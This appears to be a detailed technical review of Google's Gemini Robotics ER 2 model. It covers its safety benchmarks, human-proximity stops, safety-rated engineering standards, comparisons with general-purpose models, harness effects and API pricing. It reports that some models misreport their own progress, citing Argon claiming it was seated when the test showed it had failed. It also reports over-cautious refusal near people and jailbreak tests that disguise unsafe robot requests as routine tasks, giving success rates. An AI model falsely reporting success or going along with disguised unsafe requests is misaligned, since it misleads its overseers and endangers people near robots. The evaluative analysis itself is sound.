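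A second safeguard helps less when it tends to miss the same hazards as the first. If two safeguards each miss 10% of hazards independently, only 1% get past both. If the second misses half of the hazards that the first missed, 5% get past both. This could easily happen when ER 2 and the VLA rely on the same camera and the room is dark. Some hazards have only one safeguard. The robot's force and collision limits won't stop the coffee from reaching the toddler, so only the planner or a person nearby can prevent it.

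### ASIMOV-2.0 and its method

Google's safety tests for ER 2 grew out of a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) presented the second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They used generative AI to turn robots' operating limits and accounts of real injuries into photorealistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe.

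With this method, researchers can produce many dangerous scenes based on real accidents without endangering anyone. But a generated video may be clearer than what a robot sees, because a robot's own arm often blocks part of its view and its camera shakes when it walks.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, describes the benchmark's three parts:

- ASIMOV-Injury tests whether a model understands a physical risk and how severe the injury could be, from text, images or video.
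- ASIMOV-Constraints tests whether it obeys the limits of a particular robot body, such as its maximum force or reach.
- ASIMOV-Video tests whether it notices a risk as it develops.

Timing matters in the video part of the safety tests because a correct warning can come too late to prevent harm. On its safety page, Google DeepMind shows a model analysing a clip of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies the risk as electric shock and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

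According to *ARC*, every major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and a picture together. At a 30% rate, a robot making five such decisions would avoid any violation only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), if the errors were independent. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

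As a remedy, Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason explicitly about the safety limits in their system instructions before answering, and these models were the best at obeying constraints. The written reasoning also helps developers find the cause of an error. If a robot tries to lift a box that is too heavy, the text may show whether the model failed to apply the weight limit or misestimated the box's weight.

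### Safety Instruction Following

Google reports ER 2's results on a test called Safety Instruction Following. Hansen and Xu say it measures how well a model adheres to physical constraints during reasoning tasks. By that description, it closely resembles ASIMOV-Constraints.

Suppose a developer tells ER 2 that its robot can lift no more than 5 kg, and a person asks the robot to clear a table. The table holds a mug, a laptop and a closed cardboard box. ER 2 has to remember the limit, estimate each object's weight from the picture and leave anything too heavy on the table. It should also tell the person what it left, or they may assume the job is done.

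The model could fail at any of these points, and some failures have nothing to do with obedience. For example, the model can't tell from a picture whether the box contains pillows or books. A robot with force sensors in its arm can measure the box's weight by lifting it slightly. The developer's program could then send the weight to ER 2, or refuse to continue if it is above 5 kg.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 and other frontier models. They show the scores only in a chart, and they don't say in the text how many cases the test contains or how Google scores an answer that obeys one constraint and breaks another. In the model card, Google DeepMind calls the improvement "significant gains" and refers back to the chart.

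The number of remaining errors matters more here than the size of a gain. A model that improved from 60% to 80% would still break a safety rule one time in five, while a model that improved by just 1.5 points, from 98% to 99.5%, would do so once in 200 cases.

The test also needs to measure useful work, such as the share of permitted objects that the model attempts to move. A model that refuses to move anything would never break a weight limit, so it would rank first on violation rate alone.

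Developers can help by writing specific rules. "Don't lift anything over 5 kg" is easier to check than "be careful with heavy things". Such rules belong in the system instructions, which are kept when the session is compressed.

### Human Proximity and the humanoid that stops

Google's other main safety score for ER 2 comes from Human Proximity, a test of how well a model detects people near the robot. Hansen and Xu again place ER 2 ahead of ER 1.6 and the other frontier models, with the figures in the same chart.

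They also describe a demonstration in which ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume work by itself only once the area is clear. In her account of the release, Parada explains that ER 2 does this through "safety tool calls". The model detects a person in the camera image and calls a function that brings the robot to a safe stop.

The stop function has to suit the robot. Cutting the power works well for stopping many fixed arms, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright and could hurt someone nearby if it collapsed. Its stop function should bring the hands and feet to rest while the balance controller keeps running. ER 2 must also be able to call this function while the robot is walking, so the walking function should return without waiting for the walk to finish.

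Deciding that a person is too close requires estimating their distance as well as detecting them. With the depth errors mentioned earlier for general-purpose models (10% to 31%), the estimate for a person 2 m away would be off by 20 to 62 cm. Google hasn't said whether the humanoid had a depth sensor or what distance counted as "nearby".

In the demonstration, resuming safely is harder than stopping. Detecting one person is enough for ER 2 to stop, but it should resume only if the area is clear, which an empty camera image doesn't prove. The person may have bent down behind a table or walked behind the robot. A developer could require the robot to look in several directions before resuming, or to wait for a signal from a sensor that covers the whole area.

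False alarms are less dangerous than missed detections but may be more common. If ER 2 checks the scene once a second and wrongly detects a person in 1% of empty pictures, the robot will stop unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. Staff would soon want to switch the feature off. The developer could require two detections in a row before the robot stops, but that would delay every necessary stop by a second.

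*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called RoboRisk and found that some general-purpose models became overly cautious when people were near a physical robot but worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. The study didn't test ER 2.

Hansen and Xu don't say how many times the humanoid stopped correctly, how often it failed to stop, or how people approached it. The demonstration shows that ER 2 can see a person, stop a robot and restart it. To measure the failure rate, a developer would need to test the actual robot many times, including with people who crouch, carry large boxes or approach from the side.

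### ASIMOV-Agentic

Google introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic along with ER 2. It tests what a model does as the planner in charge of a robot, while the older tests mostly cover how the model understands a scene. Hansen and Xu list four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the environment, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification.

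Parada describes the first of these as refusing "unsafe tool calls from a VLA". The wording is confusing because in Google's system ER 2 calls the VLA, not the other way round. She probably means that ER 2 should refuse to make calls that would have the VLA do something unsafe.

The following cases are made up, but they show how the right response differs and how a model can err on either side:

| Request | Right response | Too bold | Too cautious |
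|---|---|---|---|
| Give the toddler the hot coffee | Refuse the call | Hand over the cup | Refuse to carry any drink to anybody |
| Put a 12 kg box on the shelf, with an arm that can lift 5 kg | Say that the task is impossible | Try, and drop the box | Refuse to lift a 2 kg box as well |
| Throw away the old papers, with two piles on the desk | Ask which pile | Pick a pile | Ask again about every sheet |

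Refusal and feasibility need separate scores. Lifting the 12 kg box isn't a harmful request, and a model could be very good at recognising bad intentions but unable to judge whether a load is too heavy for the robot. A model that refused the coffee request because it judged the cup too heavy would give the right answer, but the same reasoning wouldn't protect a child if the cup were lighter.

Asking a person is the most difficult of these abilities to score, because it depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, C is the cost of acting on a wrong guess and A is the cost of asking, the model should ask when

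p × C > A

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to answer a robot's question. If throwing away the wrong pile of papers would mean two hours of reprinting, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 0.3%. If putting a cup on the wrong shelf would mean 40 seconds of moving it later, the robot should ask only when that chance is above 50%. A planner that uses the same threshold for both will either throw away papers people need or ask unnecessary questions about cups.

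The rule also works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate. When a model is 99% sure, it should be wrong about once in a hundred cases. If it's wrong once in ten, it will throw away a lot of papers without asking. To test this, a researcher has to compare the model's confidence with its results over many cases, not just count how often it asked.

The two launch posts and the model card contain no ASIMOV-Agentic score for ER 2 in their text and refer readers to a separate document, *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report*, for the details. Google has published the benchmark's data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, so outside researchers can run the test on ER 2 and its competitors. They can't do the same for Google's progress scores, which are based on undisclosed videos. As with ERQA, though, later models may have been trained on the questions.

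*ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. The benchmark tests a model under fixed conditions and can't establish what a particular robot should be allowed to do at a particular site. For example, a rule against carrying hot liquids might be essential in a nursery but pointless in a warehouse.

### Resistance to disguised requests

All the tests so far assume that the person giving the instructions means well. On 10 November 2026, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test for cases where the person does not. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to break its own rules, here by presenting an unsafe request as a routine task. The benchmark has several hundred prompts covering dozens of types of situations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

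ER 2 resisted 82% of such attempts, and Google's newer general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%. 凤凰网 attributes both figures to Google's blog and presents them as ASIMOV-Jailbreak scores. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports the same figures but says Google didn't identify the 99.5% as a score on that benchmark.

ER 2 went along with 18% of the requests and Argon with 0.5%, a 36-fold difference. If the test had 400 prompts, ER 2 would have failed on 72 and Argon on two. Two failures would be too few for a precise estimate, and Argon's true rate could be as high as 1.8%, which is still only a tenth of ER 2's.

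A determined person can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 63%. At 0.5% per attempt, it would be 2.5%. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one request may refuse similar ones, which would lower these odds, but someone who learns from each refusal could raise them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that no set of defences will stop every new attack by a determined adversary.

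This matters more for a robot than for a private chatbot because it may take spoken instructions from anybody in the room. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting instructions only from known users and limiting the functions that ER 2 can call. A function that passes any phrase to a capable VLA is much easier to exploit than one that moves a gripper between three marked places, so an independent program should check the phrase first.

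The score doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would resist 100% of jailbreaks. EconoTimes notes that Google presented the benchmark as a test of jailbreak resistance, not as a broad measure of robot safety.

Developers also can't get Argon's resistance by switching to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that Google announced on the same day. 凤凰网 points out that the 99.5% figure applies only to Argon.

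### "Our safest model" and the ban on safety-critical use

Hansen and Xu call ER 2 "our safest model". Parada more narrowly calls it Google's safest robotics model to date on the benchmarks for following safety constraints and for human proximity. Her description is better because it names the tests. It is also consistent with the November results, in which a different Google model was far more resistant to jailbreaks.

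In the model card, Google DeepMind forbids using its robotics models for safety-critical work. The ban covers healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to "death, personal injury, or property damage". Users must also exercise discretion before using the models in production, commercial or public settings.

These statements are consistent because "safest" compares ER 2 with earlier models, and the safest of several models may still not be safe enough for a hospital. But a reader who sees only the launch post could easily assume that ER 2 is safe enough, particularly as Hansen and Xu follow the phrase with an account of a humanoid stopping for a person.

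The ban is hard to apply to that example. If a humanoid is strong enough that it must stop when somebody comes near, a failure to stop could foreseeably injure them. Relying on ER 2 alone to prevent this would be safety-critical use, but a developer with a separate, certified stopping system could argue that ER 2 was only planning the task. The model card doesn't discuss this distinction, though whether a use is allowed may depend on it.

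Google DeepMind's safety page, written for the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 models, is more explicit. Those models also stop work when they detect a person entering their area, but the company describes this as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It adds that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot and that users are responsible for using them safely. ER 2 may well detect people better than its predecessors, but neither launch post describes its detection as safety-rated.

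### What a safety-rated stop has to show

In engineering, a manufacturer can call a safety function "safety-rated" only after defining exactly what it does, such as stopping an arm before a person can reach it. The manufacturer must also show that the function will almost never fail when needed, that it responds within a known time, and that a fault puts the system in a safe state. For example, if somebody cuts the cable of a safety-rated sensor, the robot stops.

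The international standard ISO 13849 grades the reliability of safety functions on five performance levels, from a to e. For many robot safety functions, engineers have traditionally aimed for level d, which allows one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours.

A model that detects 99% of the people approaching a robot would have an excellent benchmark score, but if people approach ten times an hour, it would miss someone every ten hours on average. To meet even the lower limit of level d, it could miss only one approach in ten million. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million approaches without a miss, or three million hours of work. A thousand robots running day and night would need about four months.

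Manufacturers of safety equipment calculate the figure mainly from the known failure rates of components, rather than testing for that long. They also design the system so that one faulty part can't disable it. For example, two separate channels may monitor the same area and check each other. These methods are hard to apply to ER 2. A vision model can overlook a crouching person even when every component is working, and a calculation based on component failures would leave that error out. A second copy of ER 2 checking the first would probably overlook the same person.

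An average also treats all test cases as equally important. If children on the floor make up 1% of a test and standing adults make up the rest, a model that detects every adult but misses every child scores 99%, yet it would give a nursery almost no protection. The safety case for a robot has to cover the worst situation that could reasonably arise at its site. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* argues that the world is too open-ended for training to cover every situation.

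Response time creates a separate obstacle. Engineers set the minimum distance between a person and a moving robot by working out how far the person could walk before the robot stops:

D = v × (t₁ + t₂)

Here v is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 m/s, t₁ is the time the system needs to react, and t₂ is the time the robot needs to stop. The full calculation also adds the robot's own movement and a margin for measurement errors. If a laser scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in 0.3, the distance is 0.64 m. With ER 2, even a stop function that bypasses the VLA might take 0.9 seconds to react in a good case and 2.6 in a slow one, which gives 1.9 m and 4.6 m. An engineer has to use the longest possible reaction time, but a model that runs on distant servers has no upper limit because the connection may fail.

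A certified system also has to be checked again whenever it changes. ER 2 is a preview that Google can update or replace, as it did with ER 1.6, so a safety case that depended on the model's behaviour would need new evidence each time.

ER 2 can still make a robot safer if a safety-rated system stands behind it. A laser scanner stops the robot when anything comes within a set distance, but it can't distinguish a person from a trolley or predict that a child is about to run. ER 2 could detect the child from across the room and pause the work early. It could also keep the coffee out of the child's hands, which the scanner can't do. If ER 2 fails to detect the child, the scanner will still stop the robot when the child comes within the set distance.

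## Comparison with general-purpose AI models on robot tasks

When Google released ER 2 in July, its charts showed the model outperforming general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger general-purpose models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. A developer choosing a planner in December needs to know whether ER 2's robotics training still makes up for the newer models' better reasoning.

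There is no known independent score for ER 2 that would settle how it compares with general-purpose models on robot tasks, although a small test could easily have gone unnoticed. The outside evidence is therefore indirect and comes from tests of other models.

Before ER 2 was released, the January 2026 paper *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* pointed out that Google's ER models need robotics-specific training and asked whether general-purpose agents could do as well without it.

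### Ten models in the Embodied Agent Arena

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* presents a broad test called the Embodied Agent Arena. Its 1,000 cases come from 32 existing sources and a new set of 168 geometry problems. The ten models it tests are all general-purpose, so they don't include any Gemini Robotics ER model.

The cases cover geometry, spatial reasoning, affordance (where to touch an object to use it), task planning and manipulation. The researchers gave every model the same tasks, with the functions that each original benchmark supplied, and added no perception or control software of their own. Nine of the models answered most questions about pictures and video five times, and Fable answered them three times. Each model had one attempt at each of the 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks.

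| Model | Spatial reasoning | Task planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Fable | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Sol | 60.7% | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-397B | 50.6% | 19.1% | 9.9% |
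| Qwen-27B | 48.0% | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Argon came first in spatial reasoning and second in both planning and manipulation. Astra's lead in planning is fairly clear, at 126 tasks to Argon's 110. Opus 5.5's lead in manipulation is much less clear, at 87 tasks to Argon's 80. One source supplied 50 of the 182 tasks and favored Opus. When the researchers weighted all 13 sources equally, Argon led by 47.4% to 44.5%.

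The gap between Google's two models matters most for ER 2. Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by about 22 percentage points in planning and 25 in manipulation. ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, an older model in the same line as 3.8 Flash. If 3.5 Flash would have done no better than 3.8 Flash, the robotics training would have to add at least about 22 points in planning for ER 2 to match Argon. That is possible, since ER 2 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash by 13.5 points at judging progress from video, but a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

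In one set of manipulation tasks, the robot had to reach five goals in order. Fable and Sol each reached the first goal in at least seven of ten attempts, but Fable never reached the third and Sol reached it only once. Fixing faulty code rarely led to success. Of 65 attempts with a programming error, 62 later ran code without one, but only three completed all five goals.

Models also stopped too early. All ten failed all eight tasks that involved sitting down. In one of these, Argon approached a couch, called the sitting function, reported that it was seated and stopped after 44 rounds, but the test's check showed that it had failed. ER 2's success detection is meant to catch this kind of mistake, so a specialist model might have an advantage that the Arena couldn't show.

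ER 2 would probably help less with precise movements, where a planner depends heavily on the vision-language-action model (VLA) or controller that carries out its plan. Opus 5.5 could stack cubes but could not plug in a charger, which had to be within 5 mm of the right position and about 11 degrees of the right angle.

### Language models in control of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested language models without a VLA. In its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published on 25 November, the models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. They worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot.

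The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, playing a melody on a toy piano, delivering checkmate on a chessboard and watering plants. Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Complete success earned 100 points, and partial progress earned partial credit.

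| Model | Average score | Complete successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top three places, so any Gemini model in the test came fourth or lower. Astra's lead of 18 successes is unlikely to be luck. Fable and Sol are practically tied.

The results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra was perfect at playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

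A planner like ER 2 would normally leave such movements to a VLA. The dishwasher result is therefore little evidence of how well these models would plan if they could call a dexterous VLA. It also doesn't show that ER 2 would do better, because fitting a plate into a rack is hard for VLAs too.

The format also favours models that code well. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by a company that evaluates robot models, compares 21 language models on robot control and on 13 coding benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. ER 2 could be excellent at judging whether a dish is in the rack and still do badly on a test that requires it to write code for a humanoid's hands.

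### How the surrounding software changes a score

A harness is the software that connects a model to a robot. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, divides the harness into five parts, which select the information the model receives, offer it tools, maintain the plan, store memories and check whether each step worked. The model may call ready-made skills, send movement targets directly to the robot's controller, or write a program that carries out several actions.

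Suppose two teams test the same model on picking up a cup. The first team gives the model a camera image and a function that moves the gripper to a given position. The second gives it a function called `grasp`, which finds the cup, chooses a grip and plans a path around obstacles. The second team will almost certainly report a higher score, because its software handles most of the difficult parts.

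Google's demonstration of Argon relies on a lot of help from the model's harness. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Rao (2026) describes how the model used a simple arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. The harness drew a grid on the wrist camera's picture with positions marked every two centimetres, a crosshair where the fingers would meet, and brackets showing how far they were open. Argon could read the mug's position off the grid instead of estimating it. It also had functions for grasping, for lowering an object until it touched something, and for looking again after a failed grasp. This is sensible engineering, but the task would be much harder for a model working from a plain picture.

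Results on RoboDojo, a benchmark with simulated and real robots, are also hard to compare. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that evaluations of GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo differ in where the model gets its knowledge of the tasks and in how many actions it may take. Both differences can change the result a great deal.

Eight of the tasks in *RoboDojo* (2026) test whether a robot can apply familiar skills to unfamiliar goals. If a harness includes instructions for reaching those goals, the score no longer shows whether the model could have worked out how to reach them itself. A larger action budget can also raise the score by allowing more retries. If each attempt at a grasp has an independent 30% chance of working, a budget of four attempts raises the success rate from 30% to 76%. If two equally capable models were tested with these different budgets, a reader who saw only the success rates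 would think one was more than twice as good as the other.

Changing one part of the harness at a time is the best way to measure its effect. RoboColiseum, a Chinese platform for testing robots in simulation, did this with GPT-6 Astra. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives the results for ten tasks:

| Harness | Success rate | Effort per task |
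|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 16.7 planning decisions and 118.8 action steps |
| Without feedback on how far each movement missed its target | 80% | 35.6 planning decisions |
| Without depth measurements | 80% | 158.2 action steps |

With ten tasks, the drop from 90% to 80% may come from a single task, so the doubling of planning decisions is stronger evidence. Without the feedback, Astra could still see the current picture and the robot's posture, but it took many more tries to make progress.

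Memory had an even larger effect in a separate test with four arrangements of blocks. Astra completed all four when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without the record, it completed only two, and its average time rose from 65 minutes to 132, partly because it kept repeating similar movements after it had already picked up the block.

A harness can also make up for a lack of ready-made skills. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system in which a supervising agent combines several candidate solutions into one. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied the level of control, starting with direct motor commands, to find out how far language models' strengths carry over to robots.

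A ranking of models therefore ranks each model together with its harness. ER 2 comes with its own harness features, such as the streaming endpoint and the heartbeat, so it might do well with Google's sample code and poorly in a harness built around a coding agent.

### What specialisation may still buy

RoboColiseum also compared general-purpose models with specialised ones. Its overall scores in October were close:

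| Model | Type | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Specialised | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Specialised | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 75.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | 70.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General-purpose | 66.86 |

The total scores don't show how much the two kinds of model differ in their skills. The specialised models scored between 63 and 66 on general manipulation, while the general-purpose ones scored between 39 and 47. But Opus, Astra and Sol beat every specialised model in the comparison on both following instructions and spatial understanding.

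The specialised models here are policies that produce movements, so their success supports using models like Google's VLAs more than it supports using ER 2, which does the planning. The results suggest that general-purpose models are already strong at planning, so a developer could keep the VLA and replace ER 2 with Opus or Astra.

The better arguments for ER 2 are speed and cost. RoboColiseum ran the other three general-purpose models at a high reasoning level but ran Argon at medium, because at high it answered too slowly for large-scale testing. This may have lowered Argon's score, but a robot's developer would face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Argon also tends to produce long outputs. On a general (non-robot) set of tests in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. ER 2 should be faster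 and cheaper because it is based on a Flash model.

Playground reports that the best language model completed about one in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks with real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in tokens, which works out to about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

More generally, if an attempt costs a, succeeds with probability p, and costs an extra f to clear up when it fails, the average cost of one success is

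(a + (1 − p)f) / p

Suppose a specialist succeeds on 5% of attempts, half the general-purpose model's rate, but costs only $1 per attempt. If failures cost nothing, the specialist costs $20 per success and the general-purpose model $115. If each failure breaks $20 worth of crockery, the specialist costs $400 per success and the general-purpose model $295. A cheap planner is therefore a good choice for sorting laundry, where dropping a sock does no harm, but possibly a poor one for loading glasses. The specialist's figures are invented because nobody has published such costs for ER 2.

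The remaining argument for ER 2 over general-purpose models is its robot-specific video skills. In Google's July comparison, it led by 11 points at judging progress. But that comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon, and Google hasn't published an updated one.

### Why general-purpose models may overtake it

General-purpose models have improved quickly on robot tasks. In Playground's index, which combines results from many robot benchmarks, language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed only to control robots. For two years, going by the index's ratings, the leader's odds of outscoring π0, a VLA from 2024, on the same benchmark took roughly five months to double. The doubling time has fallen to around five weeks since September. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released within eight days of each other, account for most of the recent gain, so it is too early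 to treat five weeks as a stable trend.

Google now recommends a general-purpose model, Argon, for several of ER 2's jobs. Rao presents Argon as a model for controlling robots, understanding physical scenes and estimating progress, and reports that it scored 87% on ERQA, higher than any other frontier model. Google's text gives no ERQA score for ER 2. In another demonstration by Rao, Argon had Spot throw away drinks cans in a pedal bin. The model built a simulated copy of the bin and practised balancing on three legs before Spot stepped on the real pedal. This is a harder task than fetching popcorn, but a selected video doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

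An earlier specialist model, ER 1.5, was slightly worse than the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro at grading robot videos in the test by Lee and colleagues. Argon is also far better than ER 2 at resisting jailbreaks.

The two kinds of model may be converging. Playground believes that AI companies are now fine-tuning their general-purpose models for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, and Fable 5.2 rates 190 points higher. These gaps hardly shrink when Playground also accounts for a broader test of ability, so general intelligence doesn't explain them. This shows that something besides coding and general ability has improved, but Playground acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause. If its explanation is right, Astra's success is partly evidence that robot training works.

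Google's general-purpose models have improved less on robot tasks than the GPT models have. From Gemini 4 Argon to its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose by 20 points but the robot rating rose by only 70, or about 1.5 times the odds. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by only seven points but the robot rating rose by 317, or about six times the odds. A Gemini 4 model might therefore gain a lot from ER 2's additional training. Google has rebuilt the ER line on newer base models before, and some of ER 2's current disadvantage may be due to the age of its base model.

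A general-purpose model such as Astra or Argon is probably the better planner for an unfamiliar task that requires a lot of reasoning, if the robot can wait. ER 2 seems better suited to frequent, quick checks on a familiar task. The evidence for both judgements is indirect, and a direct test could easily prove them partly wrong.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would have each planner control the same robot and VLA, with identical functions and descriptions. The planners would receive the same camera images at the same rate, the same depth measurements, and the same record of earlier actions. They would also start from the same scenes, with the same amount of practice.

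The choice of models matters as much as the test conditions. The test should include Gemini 3.5 Flash, to isolate the effect of the robotics training, and Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, to help developers choose a planner. Both comparisons are needed because ER 2 might beat 3.5 Flash by a wide margin and still lose to Astra.

Comparisons would be better with a time limit and a spending limit for each task. Giving every model the same number of tokens would penalise those that reason at length, and an unlimited budget wouldn't show how slow they are. The scene should also keep changing while the model reasons, as it would when a robot is pouring coffee. The researchers should publish results at several reasoning levels, so that developers can see how much a slower answer improves the result.

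Using the same harness for every model can still favor one of them. Functions designed for a coding agent suit Astra, while a heartbeat once a second suits ER 2. Researchers could run the test once with a common harness, to compare mainly the models, and again with the best harness each company can supply, to compare the systems that developers can build.

Sensors, or people who don't know which planner was used, should decide whether each attempt succeeded, because the planners' own reports are unreliable. If one planner succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, researchers need about 350 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three minutes per attempt, that is about 18 hours of robot time for each planner, which a university laboratory could easily manage.

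## Access, terms of use and the Mercedes-Benz trial

ER 2 has been in public preview since 30 July, so a university laboratory could get access within minutes. Developers can try the model in Google AI Studio, a website for experimenting with Google's models, or call it from their own programs through the Gemini API. To use the API, they need a key, a secret code Google uses to identify whom to bill. They must also restrict what the key can do, because Google rejects requests made with unrestricted keys.

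The other parts of the test would be harder to get:

| Model | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| ER 2, through the Gemini API and AI Studio | Any developer in a supported region |
| ER 2, on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Companies in an early-access programme |
| Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 (VLAs) | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (VLA) | Google's robotics partners |

The Agent Platform is Google's cloud service for large companies and offers extra support, security and reserved computing capacity. A factory owner would probably want all three, but in September Google Cloud was still telling companies to ask their account team for access to ER 2 on the platform. Developers can join a waiting list for the July VLAs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Google hasn't said whether it will open Gemini Robotics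 2.5 to the public, 凤凰网 reports. Most developers can therefore pay to use Google's planner but have to supply their own VLA or controller.

The laboratory would also struggle to isolate the effect of ER 2's robotics training, which would require comparing ER 2 with its base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Since 8 October, Google has redirected API requests for 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The Agent Platform may still offer 3.5 Flash, which was on Google Cloud's price list in November.

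### The cost of an hour of monitoring

The ER 2 prices below come from two websites that track AI prices, CloudPrice for the standard endpoint and Maxim AI's *gemini-robotics-er-2-streaming-preview Cost Calculator* for the streaming endpoint. The other prices come from Google.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ER 1.6 (May 2026) | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| ER 2, standard | $2.00 | $10.00 |
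| ER 2, streaming | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (from 1 December) | $4.00 | $20.00 |

If the trackers are right, developers who moved from ER 1.6 to ER 2's standard endpoint now pay twice as much per token, and they couldn't stay on ER 1.6 because Google shut it down. ER 2 is half the price of Argon, although the two cost the same until the end of November because Google was selling Argon at an introductory rate.

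In its billing rules for live models, Google Cloud counts 258 tokens for each image and 25 for each second of sound. At ER 2's maximum of one picture a second, the pictures for one hour come to:

3,600 × 258 = 928,800 tokens

At the streaming price, that costs 93 cents. Sound adds 9 cents if it costs the same per token as images, and a text heartbeat every second adds 28 cents. Assuming ER 2 answers each heartbeat in 20 tokens, its answers add 36 cents. The total is about $1.66 an hour.

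This assumes that Google charges for each token once. But Google Cloud bills sessions with its Gemini 3 live models by the turn, meaning one input and the model's reply, and each turn includes all the tokens still in the session's history. The rule doesn't mention ER 2, but if it applies, Google would charge for the old pictures again at every heartbeat. With the default compression, the history would vary between about 52,000 and 105,000 tokens after the first five minutes, and an hour would cost about $276.

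| One hour, one picture a second | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Streaming, pictures only, each billed once | $0.93 |
| Streaming, with sound, heartbeats and answers, each billed once | $1.66 |
| The same, with the whole history billed at every heartbeat | $276 |
| The same, with the history cut to about ten seconds | $15 |
| Standard endpoint, a separate request every second, no sound | $3.14 |

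Caching, which makes repeated input cheaper, isn't available on the streaming endpoint. A developer can lower costs there by keeping a shorter history or sending fewer heartbeats. For plain monitoring, the standard endpoint may be cheaper even at twice the price per token, because a separate request doesn't need to include any history.

Reasoning always costs extra because Google bills thinking tokens as output. At 200 thinking tokens per answer, it would add $3.60 an hour on the streaming endpoint and $7.20 an hour on the standard one. Checking the bill from a ten-minute session is a sensible precaution before leaving a robot on overnight.

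### What preview status means for a robot maker

ER 2 was still in preview in early December. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists no newer ER model and no change to ER 2 up to 3 December.

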